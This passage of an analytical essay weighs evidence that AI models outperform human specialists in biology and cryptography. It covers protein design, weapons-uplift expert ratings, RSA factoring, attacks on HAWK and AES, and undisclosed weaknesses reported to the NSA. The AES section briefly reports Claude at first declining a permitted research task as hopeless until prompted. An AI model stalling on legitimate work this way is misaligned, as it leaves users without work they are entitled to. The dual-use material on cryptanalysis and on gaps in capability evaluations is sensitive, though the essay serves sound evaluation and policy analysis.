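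This is a software baseline, which most evaluations lack, but Anthropic describes its use of ESM-2 as "naive". A specialist would probably adapt the tool to the problem first, just as a good engineer would write project-specific rules for CodeQL. No people took part either. The result shows that a general model can beat a specialist tool used in a basic way, but it doesn't show whether the model can beat a specialist who knows how to use the tool.

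A second test in the same report did include people. Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to engineer gene therapies, had given 57 biologists with machine-learning skills a design problem: work out from a small set of measurements which RNA sequences performed best, then propose better ones. Dyno told them to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing and did about as well as the best of them. One of its eight attempts at predicting performance beat every human score.

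The test gave people and AI similar amounts of time on a problem with unpublished answers, so it is one of the fairest comparisons available. However, Dyno has been collecting the human scores since 2018, and biologists' tools have improved a great deal since then. The problem was also deliberately short, and Anthropic said the April version's implications for longer work were unclear.

Laboratory measurements provide better evidence than graders' opinions because they don't depend on whether an expert finds an idea convincing. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets. Outside laboratories confirmed 354 working designs for 14 of the targets. Between 23% and 35% of the designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical industry project. On one target, 40%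 of Mythos Preview's designs worked, while 3.7% of entrants' designs had worked in an earlier competition.

The competition figure's value as a baseline for people with specialist software depends on who entered and what tools they used. An open competition attracts beginners as well as experts, and an average over all entries doesn't show what the best entrants could do. The industry rate is a better guide to professional work, but success rates vary so much between targets that a fair comparison would have to use the same ones. The new designs are good evidence that Claude can do useful protein engineering, but weaker evidence that people with good software couldn't have done as well.

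Another Anthropic test addressed the limits of human experts more directly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes 99 data-analysis problems that Anthropic gave to panels of up to five experts. At least one expert solved 76 of the problems, and no expert solved the other 23. Mythos Preview answered 82.6% of the 76 correctly.

Anthropic acknowledges that a larger or different panel might have solved some of those 23 problems. If each expert had a 20% chance of solving a problem, a panel of five would fail about a third of the time. Some problems may also have no solution. If a model reliably solved several of the 23, it would be worth giving those problems to more experts for longer. According to The Decoder, Claude's performance on the hard problems was still fragile.

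### How reviewers judged novelty

Anthropic's judgments about novel weapons depend heavily on experts who work with a model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it provides crucial insights that few experts could.

In April, more than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview and gave it a median score of 2, with no one giving it a 4. Anthropic reports that the experts found the model excellent at summarising research but not consistently able to produce new biological ideas. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 also fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The company thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it restricted the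 model's biological abilities to vetted users.

The September assessment of Mythos 5.1 was firmer. Anthropic reports that the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new, and that it tended to return to the same design however people worded the request. Specialists and generalists both said that it didn't supply ideas they lacked. Most of those in the crop exercise also said that they couldn't have finished without it. The two opinions are compatible, because a tool can save months of work without contributing an original idea.

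Even a score of 4 would not show that no human could have produced the result, because the scale describes insights that a few people could already provide. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also concerns wider access, though for skilled scientists rather than beginners. Reviewers have no published scale for judging whether any human team could have had the idea.

The panels were also small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, objects that some of these judgements may come from fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. One of those three gave the model a 0 and the other two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, so replacing one reviewer could change the result considerably. The post also criticises Anthropic for not having outsiders check the verdict. Anthropic concedes that its reviewers used an earlier version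 without safeguards, which may have shown the model's weaknesses more strongly than the final version.

The September verdict came in the same month that Anthropic credited Mythos 5 with finding the previously unpublished CRISPR-like system. In that search, the agents could check a pattern against a fixed database. A new design made from an open-ended request has no comparable check until somebody tests it in a laboratory. A low rating for ideas in conversation is therefore weak evidence about what the same models might find when they have data to search.

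## Cryptography: known methods, new results and an undisclosed discovery

Cryptographers design mathematical methods that keep data private and show who sent it, and they learn which methods to trust by trying to break them. They can check some discoveries on an ordinary computer, whereas biologists would need a laboratory.

The flaws that Mythos Preview found in cryptography libraries in the spring were programmers' mistakes. Later in 2026, people using AI also made progress in attacking the underlying mathematics. Fuzzers and static analysers look for mistakes in programs, so they are little use as a baseline for this work. The baseline has to be what specialists can do with their own computers and software. Four cases from that year range from an old method run on better hardware to a discovery that its finders won't describe.

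### Factoring a record number

RSA is one of the most widely used encryption methods. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a quick way for ordinary computers to factor the product, that is, to recover the primes. Researchers measure progress in factoring on a published list of such products, the RSA challenge numbers. Numbers with more bits (binary digits) are harder to factor.

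In 2020, a team factored an 829-bit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on Schneier's blog, puts the work at roughly 2,700 core-years, or about 2,700 years on a single processor core. The team used open-source software on tens of thousands of machines and finished in a few months.

That record was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026). Both men used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models. The agents then ran the software on idle machines, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

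*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis's project took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which would require about 1,100 GPUs even if they ran continuously. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the project would have cost about $530,000, while the 2020 computation would have cost about $1.2 million at five cents per core-hour. The larger number may therefore have been cheaper to factor than the smaller one. Newer chips must explain some of that saving, and nobody has published how much came from the agents' programming.

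Using GPUs for this work was not new either. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, written when the record was 768 bits, describes moving one step of the same factoring method to a GPU. A university project, *cuda-mpqs*, factors much smaller numbers entirely on GPUs with a different algorithm.

This is the clearest of the four cases of an existing method at larger scale. The factors are new, but a few programmers who knew the software could probably have found them with a thousand GPUs. The six years without a new record are weak evidence against that, because few people have a reason to spend so much on factoring a number that isn't used to secure anything. The agents seem to have reduced the need for specialist programming, though no one has reported how long an experienced team would have taken.

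Weis said many organisations with data-centre GPUs could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys, which some old systems still use. This method still cannot practically break 2,048-bit keys, the usual minimum today, on ordinary computers.

### HAWK and the use of known tools

A browser uses a digital signature to check that a website is genuine. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could forge most of the signatures in use today, so the US standards agency NIST is choosing post-quantum replacements, which are designed to resist such computers. In 2022, it asked cryptographers to propose additional signature schemes. One proposal, HAWK, passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third.

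Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview then found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who ran the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematics behind HAWK. A group of agents read the published research, reasoned about it and ran experiments, while the researcher mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One agent dismissed the central idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

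The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, which the designers had provided as a challenge, it cuts the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's code breaks that version in a few hours. No one had deployed HAWK, and the versions meant for real use remain impractical to break. The designers could restore the lost strength by doubling the key size, but larger keys would reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack in July.

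Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that he found it especially concerning that the attack did not need fundamentally new mathematics. In his view, the attack extends well-known tools, which the model applied more thoroughly than anyone had before. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden structure would make an attack possible, but had not settled whether an attacker could find it in HAWK.

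The weakness is a new finding, and the method is a new combination of known parts. Dismissing the method for that reason would mean dismissing a great deal of human research too. An applied cryptographer who commented on Green's post argued that a result can be well worth publishing for its practical importance even when its ideas are not very original. The attack on HAWK is a good example, since Green thinks it has very likely ended HAWK's chance of becoming a standard.

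For a dangerous-capability evaluation, a more useful question is how long a specialist would have needed to see that the parts fitted together. All the parts were in the literature, so a specialist could probably have seen it eventually. The two years of review are evidence that it wasn't easy, but nobody has published how many hours the reviewers spent on this kind of attack. Green writes that too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. People have also found serious weaknesses late without AI. In 2022, researchers completely broke SIKE, another candidate for a NIST standard, with an attack that took about an hour on a laptop.

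At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, $100,000 would pay a lattice specialist for 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any specialist who was given that much paid time to work on the problem. The HAWK result is therefore better evidence that the model lets more people do this work than that it can do what experts can't, because the person directing it lacked the usual expertise. But that person was a trained researcher at the company that made the model and had far more to spend than most people.

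### A modest gain on AES

AES is the most widely used cipher for two parties who share a secret key. It scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the version Anthropic studied has ten. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, at a cost of about $100,000.

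Green calls this a modest improvement on work from 2013. An attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt about 4 × 10³¹ chosen messages, which nobody could do, and the attack doesn't work on the full cipher.

The AES result has much less practical importance than the HAWK one, but it may be stronger evidence that the model can find things specialists had missed, because AES has received far more scrutiny. However, specialists may have had little reason to spend months improving an attack that would still be impossible to carry out. The long gap since 2013 could mean either that they looked for an improvement and missed it or that few of them looked, and only a record of what they tried could show which is more likely.

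Anthropic also published the prompts. At first, Claude wouldn't engage with the problem and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas. The researcher chose the seven-round target and sent three substantive messages over the next three days. The messages contained no cryptographic ideas and told Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, keep to the target, and do proper research.

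The main idea came three days after the last of these messages. Claude had written about a billion tokens by the time it had refined the attack. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have wrongly recorded that the model could not improve on the best attack.

### What it costs to check a result

Anthropic's researchers spent much more time checking the AES result than the model spent finding it. How long a check takes depends mainly on whether anyone can run the attack. The table also includes an attack on a 13-round version of LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. Anthropic had not finished studying this attack when it announced the other two.

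| Result | How to check it | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 896-bit RSA number | Multiply the two published primes | Less than a second |
| HAWK | Run the code on the challenge version | A few hours |
| 13-round LEA | Choose a random key and see whether the attack recovers it | A few hours |
| Seven-round AES | Work through the analysis on paper and test parts of it | Nearly a month for two researchers |

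The two researchers were not cryptographers, and by the company's count they spent several hundred hours learning enough of the field, checking the attack and preparing the paper. At $200 an hour, two people working full time for four weeks would cost $64,000, nearly two-thirds of what the model cost. Specialists might have finished sooner, but they are scarce and would probably charge more.

A month of checking can show that an attack is correct without showing that it is new. To judge novelty, someone has to know the literature well enough to recognise the same idea in different notation, and Anthropic also consulted academics. The AES claim is harder still to check because the claimed novelty is that the attack is faster than earlier ones. The estimate of 200 to 800 times depends on how one measures running time, and Green points out that nobody can run the attack to see whether the improvement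 is real. A computer-checked proof could help, but a human expert would still have to check that the theorem describes the right thing.

False leads make the problem worse. Green finds that models are better at producing results that only look real than results that are real. If a model proposed ten attacks like the AES one and only one was sound, the same two researchers could need most of a year to identify it. Anthropic did not report how many unsound attacks its researchers rejected, so the figure of $100,000 per result may leave out a large part of the cost.

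Verification is easier for criminals and spies, who want attacks that work and can test them by running them. Evaluators will therefore find it hardest to confirm results like the AES one, which pose little immediate danger. Weaknesses that would take a government-sized budget to exploit are an exception, since they may be both dangerous and hard to demonstrate.

### The weaknesses that the companies did not publish

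On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of systems that hold classified information to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency's reason, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged other organisations to make the same change.

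The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he would not name the affected algorithms and said there was no immediate threat. He expected only states, not criminals, to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

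Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part in the discovery in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact discovery dates.

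Many people had confused these findings with papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. Those papers describe a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the new standards, but the attack would need a quantum computer far more capable than any that exists. Whitehouse and the two companies all said the undisclosed weaknesses were separate from the papers.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) adds that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is a forecast from unnamed people, so it is much weaker evidence than a demonstration.

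The government also asked the companies to pause this research. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had. A day later, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reported that all three had paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's nearly stopped since November. The joint statement mentions restrictions on access to the findings but no pause. The same sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind, and a rule that would let it see significant findings first.

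### What outsiders can conclude

The evidence that the discovery is real is fairly good, though only a small group has seen it. Rival companies and officials in two countries agree that it exists, but the British confirmation is weaker evidence than it seems because Whitehouse may have relied on the NSA's assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive step to take for publicity. Gutmann, in *On the persistence of lachrymatory lupines in cryptography*, sees the week's two scares as a case of crying wolf. That is a reasonable warning about how people react to such announcements, but it doesn't explain why the companies would hurry to replace their encryption.

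There is much less evidence about which methods are at risk. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues available by 4 December. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method that websites use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on common elliptic curves that works without a quantum computer. Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one of those curves was "broken".

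Cryptographers can call a method broken when an attack on it takes less work than the method's designers intended, even if the attack is impractical. HAWK is broken in this sense. Even if Schneier's source is right, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone can read encrypted messages.

Whitehouse's word "new" is also hard to interpret, though it probably means at least that nobody had published the discovery. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret, and notes that only people with access to classified information can say. The agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and it guards its successes closely. Its request for a pause doesn't show whether it already knew, because an agency might want a pause whether the discovery surprised it or exposed a weakness it was already using.

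The companies also haven't published anything that would show how they made the discovery, such as the cost, the number of failed attempts or the amount of human guidance. They may have run a known method on more computers, as in the RSA case, combined familiar tools, as with HAWK, or found new mathematics.

The joint statement also doesn't make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, it's more likely that a third company could find them with a similar model, but rediscovery by AI reveals little about what people could do without it. The companies didn't include a cryptographic hash of their findings, although Anthropic had published one for software flaws in April. They also withheld the dates, so outsiders may later find it hard to confirm what each company knew and when.

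None of the published accounts of the four cases describes specialists who worked on the same problem with the same budget but without the model. The companies may have compared their models with specialists on the undisclosed weaknesses, but they haven't said so.

### The argument over slowing research

The advice to change encryption standards doesn't depend on how the companies found the weaknesses, since governments already wanted organisations to prepare for quantum computers. Martin reports that the NCSC has kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. But Soghoian warns that a rushed change can be expensive and take important systems offline. An organisation that doesn't know which method is weak, or by how much, can't easily judge whether moving sooner is worth those risks.

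There is more disagreement about whether research should slow down. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should take care over disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues against slowing the research. She says that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. She adds that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies, and that adversaries can still make the same discoveries if American researchers stop.

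Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement. Others with less to gain make a similar case, including Soghoian, who told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the government is right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results.

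Goldwasser's argument, like the case against restricting a model, is strongest when other people can already do the same work, as anyone with enough GPUs could for RSA. If only the three companies have a capable enough model, a pause might gain some time, but perhaps not much. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind, and that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

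A pause could also reduce theft, which her argument about independent discovery doesn't cover. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. A company that stops developing attacks leaves fewer for others to steal, although it still has to protect the ones it has already found.

However, a pause could stop defenders from testing the replacements that everyone is now supposed to adopt. Mythos Preview found HAWK's weakness before any system depended on it. If Anthropic had stopped this research in the spring, human reviewers might still have found the weakness in time, but two rounds of review had already missed it.
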